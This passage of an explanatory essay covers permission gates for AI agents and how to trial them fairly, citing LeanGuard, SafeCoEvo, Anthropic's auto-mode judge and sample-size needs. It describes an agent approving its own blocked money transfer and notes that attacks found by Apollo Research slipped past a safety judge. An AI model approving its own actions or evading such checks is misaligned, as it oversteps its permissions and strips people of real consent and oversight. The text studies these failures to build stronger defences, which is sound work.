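In the transfer example, an agent that can perform the missing approval itself may respond to the rejection message by approving its own transfer. An approval that represents a person's decision has to come from outside the agent. LeanGuard's design lets the agent use each confirmation only once and ties it to one exact action, its arguments and the state at that moment, so a customer's consent to a $50 refund can't authorise a $500 one.

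### What would settle the dispute

A fair trial would fix the gate's rules before anyone sees the test tasks, which Reddy and colleagues did not do when they tested their airline gates. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) do better in *SafeCoEvo* by letting a safety system learn from one set of tasks, then freezing it and testing it on 300 others, including 200 from scenarios it has never encountered. They also count how often the agent completes its task safely, so a system can't score well by blocking everything.

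Anthropic has done something similar with attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic then improved the judge. The new judge was tested on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old judge had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old judge had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks, but the retest didn't measure how much legitimate work the stricter judge blocks.

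The trial should also use current models. Zheng, Sankar and their colleagues used mostly small ones, and Xu and Wu's results suggest that stronger models can respond differently to the same message. Each model would attempt the same tasks with no gate, with a gate that denies actions without explanation, and with a gate that explains its denials. Reviewers would label each block as right or wrong and record what the agent did next, because giving up is a loss after a wrong block but may be the best outcome after a right one.

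Such a trial would need about 8,200 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 69% and 71% of tasks solved, at the usual 5% significance level. Sankar and colleagues had 1,390. Researchers would need considerably fewer runs if they started each comparison from the same saved moment just before a block, as Shan and colleagues did with StateMirror.
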